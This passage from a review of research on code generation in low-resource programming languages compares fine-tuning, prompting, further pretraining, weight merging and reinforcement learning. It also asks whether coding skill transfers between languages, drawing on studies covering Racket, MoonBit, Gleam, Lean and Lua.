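They then fine-tuned a separate copy of each model for each language. These are pass@1 scores on HumanEval:

| Language | StarCoderBase 15B: before | After | Code Llama 70B: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lua | 26.6% | 31.0% | 41.7% | 44.9% |
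| Julia | 21.1% | 35.2% | 41.9% | 44.5% |
| Racket | 11.8% | 21.0% | 21.9% | 33.1% |
| OCaml | 6.9% | 19.9% | 23.2% | 29.3% |
| R | 10.2% | 17.3% | 23.0% | 28.5% |

StarCoderBase had scored 30.6% in Python, so training raised its Lua score to about the same level and its Julia score above it. The Julia result is more impressive because Lua had started only four points behind Python. Scores in Racket, OCaml and R improved a great deal but stayed well below the Python score. The figures are slightly inflated because the team tested each model after every pass through the data and reported the best score.

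Each of these training examples pairs a problem description with a correct program, in nearly the same form as the benchmark, so the model might have learned algorithms from them or just practised the format. To check, Cassano and colleagues fine-tuned the 1-billion-parameter StarCoderBase on the original Python functions. Its Python score barely changed, going from 15.1% to 15.0%. The same kind of examples had raised its Racket score from 4.7% to 11.3%, so the Racket gain can't be a general effect of studying solved problems.

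The team's explanation is that the model had already trained on this Python code several times, so only the translations were new to it. The simplest account of the Racket gains is therefore that the model had lacked knowledge of the language. Someone who thinks the model's reasoning is tied to syntax could still argue that it had known the algorithms only in Python and had to learn them again in Racket.

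That reply is weakened by the fact that StarCoderBase wrote the translations itself, before it had any of the extra training. Given 50 attempts at each of 1,000 sampled functions, it wrote at least one correct Racket version for 57% of them when it saw the Python code, and for 35% when it saw only the description and the first line. Fine-tuning therefore largely taught the model to do reliably what it could already do occasionally. The 22-point difference may mean that finding the algorithm was harder in Racket, but the Python code also shows what the function should do, which descriptions on GitHub often leave vague. In OCaml, seeing the Python code slightly lowered the success rate.

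More training on human-written code barely raised the small model's scores in Racket and OCaml and lowered its score in Lua. StarCoderBase had already trained on these files, so the experiment mainly tested repetition and is weak evidence against the missing-knowledge account. The Racket portion of The Stack was also mostly documentation because of a mistake with file names, so the team had to use code in the related language Scheme instead. Correctness mattered too, since the larger model scored 11.6%, no better than before, when the team trained it on untested Racket translations.

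Some of the improvement may not depend on training data in the target language. *Beyond Language Boundaries* (2025) fine-tuned StarCoderBase on Java or Python alone, and the model's scores rose in all the low-resource languages tested. Cassano and colleagues report only a Python score for the Python-tuned model in the MultiPL-T experiments. Its Racket score would have shown how much of the Racket gain required Racket training data.

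Fine-tuning can evidently make a model much more accurate in a language without making its code more idiomatic. The fine-tuned models wrote Racket somewhat as if it were Python. Two experienced Racket teachers graded 35 solutions from the small model before training and 35 after, without knowing which were which. The average style mark fell from 89.5% to 85.2%, partly because the trained model used more nested `if` expressions and more loops where a Racket programmer would use recursion.

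### Which remedy suits which model

*Enhancing Code Generation for Low-Resource Languages* (Giagnorio, Martin-Lopez and Bavota, 2025) used the MultiPL-T data to compare fine-tuning against putting help in the prompt. The table shows the results for three sizes of DeepSeek Coder, an open code model. "Examples" means two solved problems in the target language.

| Model | Racket: no help | Examples | Fine-tuned | R: no help | Examples | Fine-tuned | Python |
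|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | 7.0% | 8.4% | 18.1% | 13.9% | 14.1% | 16.7% | 61.3% |
| 7B | 20.4% | 24.6% | 31.7% | 29.6% | 30.9% | 26.4% | 74.9% |
| 33B | 32.5% | 36.2% | 28.0% | 30.2% | 38.3% | 25.3% | 67.5% |

Fine-tuning more than doubled the smallest model's score in Racket but lowered the largest model's scores in both Racket and R. In R, adding examples to the prompt barely changed the smallest model's score but raised the largest model's by 8 points. It also added 8 points for GitHub Copilot, a commercial tool that the team could not fine-tune.

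Two examples can't teach a model many algorithms, so the gain in R must come from something simpler. In one problem, the largest model had to rescale a list of numbers to run from 0 to 1. It got the arithmetic right but returned an R vector where the tests required a list. With two translations from Python to R in the prompt, it returned a list and passed. The original failure had nothing to do with reasoning, and it might not even reflect ignorance of R, since the list requirement comes from how MultiPL-E translates Python's data types.

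Giagnorio and colleagues (2025) suggest that fine-tuning harmed the 33-billion-parameter model because there was too little data to update so many weights usefully. But Cassano and colleagues had trained a model of the same family and size on almost the same Racket functions, and its score rose from 23.3% to 36.6%. They started from the base model, which had only been pretrained. Giagnorio and colleagues started from a version that had also been through instruction tuning, which teaches a model to carry out requests. Fine-tuning may have damaged what instruction tuning had added. None of these remedies brought the larger models near their Python scores.

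### Teaching models Gleam and MoonBit

In their 2026 study, Giagnorio and colleagues tried to teach models the two no-resource languages, in which the models had first scored close to zero on hard tasks. They couldn't use MultiPL-T, because a model that can't write Gleam can't translate code into it. Instead, they collected nearly all the recent public code they could find, 18,767 files in Gleam and 3,609 in MoonBit, and removed any that overlapped with the benchmarks. With the official documentation, this came to 28 million tokens of Gleam and 14 million of MoonBit. By comparison, DeepSeek Coder was originally trained on two trillion tokens.

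They compared several ways of using this material:

- **Examples in the prompt.** The system finds the five functions in the collection that are most similar to the task and shows them to the model.
- **Retrieved documentation.** A helper model plans a solution, turns each step into a search query such as "How to sort a list?", and summarizes the passages it finds.
- **Fine-tuning.** An instruction-tuned model practises writing functions from their descriptions.
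- **Further pretraining.** A base model continues to predict the next token, now on whole files and documentation.

Examples usually helped more than documentation. With five examples, o3-mini rose from 7% to 39% on HumanEval in MoonBit, but only from 1% to 12% on McEval-Hard. The team also wrote a short manual for each language that covered everything the benchmarks required, which no ordinary user could do in advance. Here is how one model, Qwen 2.5 Coder 32B, did with each kind of help (HE is HumanEval and Hard is McEval-Hard):

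| Help | Gleam: HE | MBPP | Hard | MoonBit: HE | MBPP | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6% | 10% | 0% | 11% | 18% | 1% |
| Special manual in the prompt | 16% | 25% | 2% | 32% | 39% | 7% |
| Fine-tuning | 25% | 34% | 3% | 35% | 37% | 11% |
| Further pretraining | 33% | 47% | 12% | 42% | 45% | 26% |
| Further pretraining plus weight difference | 56% | 54% | 26% | 51% | 53% | 33% |

Further pretraining did better than fine-tuning, probably because it could use far more of the material. Only functions with a description are suitable for fine-tuning, and MoonBit had just half a million tokens of these. *BatCoder* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gets round this shortage by having a model describe a piece of code, then rebuild the code from that description, and rewarding it when the result closely matches the original. The paper reports particularly strong gains in low-resource languages.

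On the hard MoonBit tasks, further pretraining raised the score from 1% to 26%. The new data was 3,609 files of ordinary code from public projects, without the ready-made exercises of MultiPL-T, and was tiny compared with the model's earlier training data. So few files are very unlikely to have taught the model the algorithms for a quarter of these tasks. Scores also rose on all three benchmarks, as one would expect if the model had mainly lacked knowledge of the language.

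The results with the manual are harder to interpret. The manual contained all the necessary facts, and on the easier benchmarks, providing it worked nearly as well as fine-tuning. But with the manual, the model scored only 7% on the hard MoonBit tasks. The model may have been unable to reason well in an unfamiliar language, or it may just have lacked practice.

### Adding instruction tuning by subtraction

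The last row of the table comes from a trick with the weights themselves. A base model that has learned MoonBit still lacks instruction tuning, which is expensive to repeat and usually depends on private data. But the developer, Alibaba, has published both the base model and its instruction-tuned version. Subtracting one set of weights from the other gives the change that instruction tuning made, and Giagnorio and colleagues add this change to the model that has learned MoonBit:

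```
W_new = W_MoonBit + (W_instruct − W_base)
```

Each W stands for all the weights of one model, and the formula applies to each weight separately. Suppose a weight is 0.50 in the base model, 0.58 after instruction tuning and 0.47 after the MoonBit training. The new value is 0.47 + (0.58 − 0.50) = 0.55. All the models must have the same size and architecture. The calculation can run without a graphics processor.

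In Gleam, this raised the HumanEval score from 33% to 56% and the McEval-Hard score from 12% to 26%. Alibaba doesn't list Gleam among the languages that the model supports, so its instruction tuning probably included little or no Gleam, yet what the model learned from that training still helped. It may have become better at solving problems, understanding task descriptions, or ending its answers cleanly.

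Results from a smaller model, Qwen 3 8B, hint that knowing a language's grammar and solving problems in it are partly separate skills. Its instruction-tuned version is also a reasoning model. Adding the weight difference more than tripled the model's syntactic errors in MoonBit, from 545 to 1,863, yet it solved more problems overall. A rough calculation from the published scores suggests that the share of correct programs among those that parsed rose from about 37% to 50%.

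Even after all this training, Qwen 2.5 Coder still scored far below its Python results of 90% on HumanEval, 83% on MBPP and 71% on McEval-Hard. But its 33% on the hard tasks in MoonBit was about the same as its scores in Racket (33%) and Haskell (32%), two languages with many times more public code. Training on a few thousand files was enough to raise the model's performance in MoonBit from the level of a no-resource language to that of a low-resource one. Most of the failures that remained after further pretraining were semantic, so grammar was no longer the main obstacle, though other gaps in the model's knowledge of the language may have been.

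Companies with their own programming language may not need to close the whole gap with familiar languages. *Teaching LLMs a Low-Resource Language* (2026) combined further pretraining with fine-tuning for Pharo, a rare language of the Smalltalk family. In several settings, the resulting models matched or exceeded the code-completion accuracy of much larger general models.

### Lean, a rare language with a strict checker

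The studies above used modest models and small budgets. Lean gives an idea of what leading models can do in a language with little public code when developers take a strong interest in it. Lean is a general programming language that mathematicians also use to write proofs a computer can check.

Lean has relatively little public code. Its main mathematics library, Mathlib, has 8,322 files (Sutherland, 2026, *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*). There is other public Lean code, but for comparison, the training set in *StarCoder* (2023) included 12.9 million Python files and about 158,000 OCaml files.

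In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He had worked it out with Claude. Maier (2026) points out in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that Alpöge released the proof only as Lean code, with no conventional paper. The code is 17 million lines long, so Claude must have written nearly all of it. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof as correct the day after its release, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

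Lean's checker is far stricter than a benchmark's tests. It accepts a proof only if every step follows from the rules, whereas a wrong sorting function may pass tests with only six inputs. The two communities also confirmed that the theorem matched the standard statement of the hypothesis, and ran the proof through several independent checkers, some written in other programming languages. Sutherland compiled all 175,187 files without an error.

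Strict checking also lets a model fix errors before they accumulate. A model that gets each line right 99.9% of the time has almost no chance of writing even 10,000 correct lines in one attempt. In Lean, it can submit one piece, read the error message and try again before building on the result. The files in this proof average only about 100 lines. The proof is therefore evidence of what a model can do with a checker and many attempts, which pass@1 doesn't measure.

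A checker can also help create training data, so a shortage of human-written code matters much less in a language where machines can write more code and check it. In MultiPL-T, translations were nearly useless as training data unless they had been tested. A proof that Lean has accepted is a safer training example than a function that has passed a few tests, and AI systems now produce many such proofs. Lean's website describes Tau Ceti, a project in which AI writes a library of mathematics under human direction and Lean checks the proofs. According to Lean's timeline, AxiomProver, a specialized system built around the language, solved 8 of 12 problems from the Putnam, a contest for undergraduates.

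How much Claude benefited from this kind of training is unknown. The proof shows that a model can reason at length in a language that looks nothing like Python. It is weaker evidence that Claude could reason this way before any training in Lean, because extensive practice could have taught it to reason in Lean as well as to write it. Only testing a model that had seen very little Lean could distinguish these explanations.

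## Does skill trained in one language carry over to another?

A model's scores in languages it hasn't practised can help to show whether training taught it one language or made it better at solving problems. As a rough approximation:

```
score in a language = P × W
```

P is the share of problems for which the model finds a working plan, and W is the chance that it then writes the plan correctly in a given language. Suppose a model finds a working plan for 40% of problems, and writes 90% of its plans correctly in Python but only 50% in Ruby. It will score 36% in Python and 20% in Ruby. Training that raises P to 50% raises these scores to 45% and 25%, while training that raises only W for Ruby does not change the Python score. The higher P adds 9 points in Python but only 5 in Ruby, so even perfect transfer can look weak in a language that the model writes badly.

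If reasoning is bound to syntax, the model has a different P for each language, and practice in Lua may raise only the P for Lua. A gain in several languages therefore counts against that view. If only one language improves, the result is ambiguous, because either P or W could have risen there.

### Practice in one language, tests in another

Wu and colleagues ran this test for *Parallel-SFT* with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta. They chose it over the stronger Qwen models because earlier work suggested that Qwen's training data contained coding benchmarks. They trained it with reinforcement learning on 6,617 problems from the contest site Codeforces and tested it on 377 others. Each problem's tests check only a program's output for given inputs, so the same problems work in every language.

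The researchers compared practice in each of three target languages (Go, PHP and Ruby) with practice in each of ten other languages. Practice in the target language steadily raised the score in that language, while practice in another language did little on average and sometimes lowered it. The result was similar when the researchers started from the base model and did their own fine-tuning.

The syntax-bound view predicts this, but the effects are small and hard to interpret. A model of this size solves few of these problems. In a related experiment, it solved only about 12% after 500 steps of practice in Python. The average also covers sources as different as C++ and Bash, so it doesn't show how well the best one transferred.

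### The same questions in eight languages

Skills transfer much better between human languages than between programming languages. A model fine-tuned on a task in English can often do it in other languages too. Wu and colleagues credit this partly to parallel text in the training data, such as documents that contain their own translations. Code has little parallel text because a source file is nearly always in one language, and a Python script for training a language model rarely has a counterpart in Ruby.

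Their remedy is to supply the missing parallels during supervised fine-tuning, before reinforcement learning starts. They took correct Python solutions to 3,111 contest questions, had a much larger model translate them, and kept only translations that passed the tests. Then they fine-tuned copies of Llama-3.1-8B on three mixtures. Each mixture had 142,000 coding examples, covered all 3,111 questions, and included the same general material:

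| Mixture | How the solutions are spread |
|---|---|
| One language | About 46 solutions per question, all in the language used later for reinforcement learning |
| Eight languages, parallel | Every question in all eight languages, with about 6 solutions in each |
| Eight languages, not parallel | About 46 solutions per question, but each question in only one of the eight languages |

The eight languages were Python, C, C++, Java, C#, JavaScript, Bash and Lua. None of the mixtures included Go, PHP or Ruby, though the model's pretraining data included them.

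After reinforcement learning in C++, the model fine-tuned on one language did worst on average across Go, PHP and Ruby. The model fine-tuned on the non-parallel mixture did better, and the one fine-tuned on the parallel mixture did best. Wu and colleagues show only curves of the three-language average, so the ranking is clearer than the size of the differences.

The parallel mixture helped only with transfer between languages. After practice in Python, the two eight-language models scored almost the same on Python tests, with 12.4% for the parallel one and 12.5% for the other. So the parallel mixture doesn't seem to have made the model better at programming in general, even though it shows each language with all 3,111 questions instead of about 390.

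Wu and colleagues trained the parallel model by reinforcement learning in Python and tested it in the other seven languages of its mixture. On average, it did better than models given both fine-tuning and reinforcement learning in the test language. They suggest that models may learn more from reinforcement learning in a language with plentiful data. In terms of the formula, fine-tuning had already raised W in all eight languages, so a higher P from training in Python could improve results in the others. This result would be hard to explain if the gains were tied to Python's syntax, but the test did not cover languages missing from the fine-tuning data.

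Parallel fine-tuning also improved transfer on a task in which the model reads a program and judges whether it solves a given problem, so the benefit isn't limited to writing code.

### Do models represent programs by what they do?

Wu and colleagues suspected that parallel fine-tuning works by making the model represent equivalent programs more similarly. Each layer of a model represents every token as a vector, a long list of numbers, and the team averaged these vectors to get one for each program. They put the program in the prompt twice and averaged only the second copy's vectors, because a model processes text from left to right and the vectors for the first copy's opening tokens carry no information about what follows.

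They did this for 312 programs, each with versions in Go, PHP and Ruby. The usual measure of similarity between vectors is the cosine, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. It can mislead here because a model may give all code similar vectors, whatever the code does. The team therefore used two measures that correct for this:

- **Retrieval accuracy** is how often a program is closer to its own translation than to any other program in that language.
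- **Adjusted cosine similarity** subtracts the similarity between unrelated programs. If a Go program has a cosine of 0.90 with its own PHP version and 0.85 with a random PHP program, the adjusted value is 0.05.

Both measures were higher after fine-tuning on eight languages than on one, and highest with parallel programs. Adjusted similarity rose mainly in the middle layers and changed little in the first and last layers, which handle the text itself.

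Across the three mixtures, transfer was better when similarity was greater, but this doesn't show that one caused the other. Parallel examples could have improved transfer in another way, such as by teaching the model that the language of an answer is a detail it can change. Wu and colleagues present the causal link as a hypothesis. Testing it would require changing the similarity directly and seeing whether transfer changed too.

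Other studies have found that models represent both what a program does and which language it is in. Utpala, Gu and Chen (2023), in *Language Agnostic Code Embeddings*, examined five older models that turn code into vectors for search. They split each vector into a part for the language and a part for the meaning. The simplest method was to subtract the average vector of all programs in that language. One model, CodeT5+, scored 89.5 out of 100 at finding a program equivalent to a given one when it searched programs in a single other language. The score fell to 49.0 when it searched several other languages together, and to 29.9 when the search also included the given program's own language. The model often ranked unrelated programs in the same language above equivalent ones in another. Removing the language part raised the score of 29.9 to as much as 41.7.

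Newer models seem to share more of their internal representations across programming languages. *How Programming Concepts and Neurons Are Shared in Code Language Models* (Kargaran, Liu and colleagues, 2025) studied CodeLlama 7B and Llama 3.1 8B as they translated code, converting the vectors in their intermediate layers into the closest words. When CodeLlama translated a loop from Java to Rust, these words included "range" and "until", which are keywords in neither language. Near the last layer, the vectors for programs were closest to those for their own translations about 90% of the time on average. However, equivalent programs in this collection use the same variable names, so the model could have matched some of them by name.

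In *Neuron-Guided Interpretation of Code LLMs*, Yin, Gu and Shen (2025) looked for neurons, the network's basic units, that mattered much more for one programming language than for others, then switched them off. In Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, switching off the 0.13% of neurons most specific to Go cut the share of Go problems solved within three attempts from 71% to 4%. The Python score fell only from 77% to 71%, no more than when the team switched off the same number of neurons at random. In Llama-3.1-8B, switching off 315 such neurons cut the Go score from 35% to 4%.

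So few neurons can hardly contain a separate ability to solve problems in Go, though they might switch one on. The simpler explanation is that they help the model write Go, while most of the network is used for several languages. That fits the missing-knowledge account better than the syntax-bound one, but the experiment doesn't show what the neurons do.

### Reinforcement learning in Lua, Julia and R

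Boruch-Gruszecki and colleagues used the input-and-output format of their benchmark to train models by reinforcement learning in low-resource languages. The training set has 5,369 Codeforces problems, and nobody has to supply solutions. The model writes 32 programs for each problem. A program gets a reward R of 1 if it passes every test and 0 otherwise, and training makes it more or less likely according to its advantage, A:

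```
A = (R − average reward of the 32) / standard deviation of the 32
```

If four of the 32 programs pass, the average is 0.125, so each correct program has an advantage of about +2.6 and each wrong one about −0.4. If none pass, the model learns nothing from that problem. The model therefore has to succeed occasionally at the start, but a very low success rate is enough. Qwen 3 4B initially passed in only 0.09% of its Fortran attempts. The team added tips on Fortran to the training prompts but left them out of the final tests.

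On Ag-LiveCodeBench-X, training raised this 4-billion-parameter model's score from 11% to 23% in Lua, from 10% to 22% in Julia, from 10% to 15% in R, from 1% to 7% in OCaml and from 0% to 15% in Fortran. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, a far stronger model overall, scored 6% in Fortran. Sonnet's low score must have had a lot to do with Fortran itself, since the small model surely didn't become the better reasoner.

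The team also tested each trained model in the languages it hadn't practised:

| Model | Practice in | Python | Lua | Julia | R |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 4B | None | 34.3% | 11% | 10% | 10% |
| | Lua | 33.0% | 23% | 6.6% | 3.0% |
| | Julia | 35.1% | 8.4% | 22% | 3.9% |
| | R | 31.6% | 9.1% | 7.9% | 15% |
| Qwen 3 8B | None | 33.5% | 11% | 9% | 9% |
| | Lua | 34.3% | 25% | 7.4% | 6.0% |
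| | Julia | 33.8% | 8.3% | 25% | 7.0% |
| | R | 34.5% | 9.9% | 7.3% | 19% |

Boruch-Gruszecki and colleagues conclude that their training does not lower performance in other languages. That is roughly true of Python, but both Qwen models got worse at each of the other three languages when they hadn't practised it. After practice in Lua, the smaller Qwen model lost 7 percentage points in R, or about 35 of the 499 problems. The conclusion fits the other three models better. SmolLM3 and Phi 4 Mini changed little in most of the languages they hadn't practised, and DeepSeek Coder 6.7B improved slightly in nearly all of them. After practice in Lua, DeepSeek Coder gained more in Julia (from 4.8% to 8.6%) than in Lua (from 7.9% to 8.9%).

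In the Python column, the smaller Qwen model's score fell slightly after practice in Lua. It should have risen if the practice had made the model better at finding algorithms in general. The model's Lua score also remained below its Python score, so the training need not have taught it any new algorithms. If the model writes nearly all its plans correctly in Python, P was about 34% before the training and 33% after it, and W in Lua rose from about 32% to 70%.

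The types of error in the programs suggest that reasoning is not bound to syntax, even though P rose only for Lua. The team had Sonnet 4 label the faults in programs for 100 problems. In OCaml, practice reduced the share of programs with syntax errors from 55% to 35%, and the share that misused functions from 60% to 32%. The share with faulty logic rose from 18% to 25%, probably because such faults are easier to see once the simpler ones have gone. The pattern was the same in the other four languages.

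Some of the models' larger gain on contest problems probably came from learning to read and print data correctly, which is a narrower skill than knowing the language. On MultiPL-E, where a solution is a function and doesn't have to read input, the smaller Qwen model gained only 3 points in Lua and Julia and 7 in R. The problems there are easier, though, which leaves less room for better reasoning to show. Input handling could also explain the losses in R, since reading input is awkward in R and a small change in how a model does it can break many programs.

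A more direct check would be to give the model correct pseudocode plans before and after training. If practice in Lua mainly raises W, the model should also become much better at turning those plans into Lua.

### Transfer in larger models

Both sets of reinforcement learning experiments used models with at most 8 billion parameters. Wu and colleagues expect their method to work in larger reasoning models but did not test any. The evidence from larger models comes from supervised fine-tuning.

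Ahmad, Narenthiran and colleagues (2025), in *OpenCodeReasoning*, fine-tuned Qwen2.5 models on contest solutions by DeepSeek-R1, including the reasoning that led to each one. A 32-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on 737,000 Python solutions scored 61.7% on LiveCodeBench's Python problems, and a copy fine-tuned only on 356,000 C++ solutions scored 60.6%. Bespoke-Stratos-32B, which other developers had trained on a much smaller set of reasoning examples, scored 30.1%, so much of what the model learned from the C++ solutions evidently carried over to Python. Transfer was weaker at 14 billion parameters, with scores of 59.4% after training on Python and 54.2% after C++.

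These examples were well suited to transfer between languages because the team had discarded any solution whose reasoning contained a block of code. The model therefore mostly learned to reason about problems in prose, and the programming language mattered mainly in the final answer.

Transfer in the other direction was much worse. For *OpenCodeReasoning-II* (Ahmad, Majumdar and colleagues, 2025), much of the same team tested models on 279 problems in both languages:

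| Model | Trained on | Python | C++ |
|---|---|---|---|
| OCR-Qwen 7B | Python | 51.3% | 4.3% |
| OCR-Qwen 14B | Python | 59.4% | 17.2% |
| OCR-Qwen 32B | Python | 61.7% | 28.3% |
| OlympicCoder 32B | C++ | 57.4% | 51.4% |
| OCR-2 32B | Both | 62.1% | 58.1% |

The Python-trained 7B model solved 95% of the easy problems in Python but 13% of the same problems in C++. C++ is a high-resource language and these problems need little reasoning, so the model probably struggled to write working C++ because its training had biased it so strongly toward Python. *OJBench* (2025), a benchmark of competition problems, shows a similar contrast between OlympicCoder and Qwen models trained on DeepSeek-R1's solutions, and attributes it to their training data.

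Training in C++ helped these models a lot in Python, which suggests that they did not learn to reason only in the language of their examples. Skill carried over less well from Python to C++, and this may be because training in the other language disrupts their knowledge of C++ more easily than their knowledge of Python. Larger models seem to carry over more skill. The Python-trained models' C++ score was 8% of their Python score at 7 billion parameters and 46% at 32 billion.

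Python training has transferred better in work on whole software projects. In *From SWE-ZERO to SWE-HERO*, Ludwig, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) trained a 32-billion-parameter coding agent on a larger model's recorded attempts to fix problems in Python projects. The agent first learned from 300,000 attempts in which the larger model couldn't run the code, then from 13,000 in which it could. It fixed 62.2% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, which are all in Python, and 44.1% of those in SWE-bench Multilingual, none of which are in Python. Without the first stage, it fixed 55.7% and 30.8%. The extra Python training added 6.5 points in Python and 13.3 points in the other languages.

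That is a large gain in languages the agent hadn't practised, after practice in only one. But the original model already knew those languages, which are widely used. Much of the work also consists of searching a project, finding the cause of a problem and making a small edit, which is similar in any language. The result is therefore better evidence that habits of software work carry over between languages than that skill in devising algorithms does.
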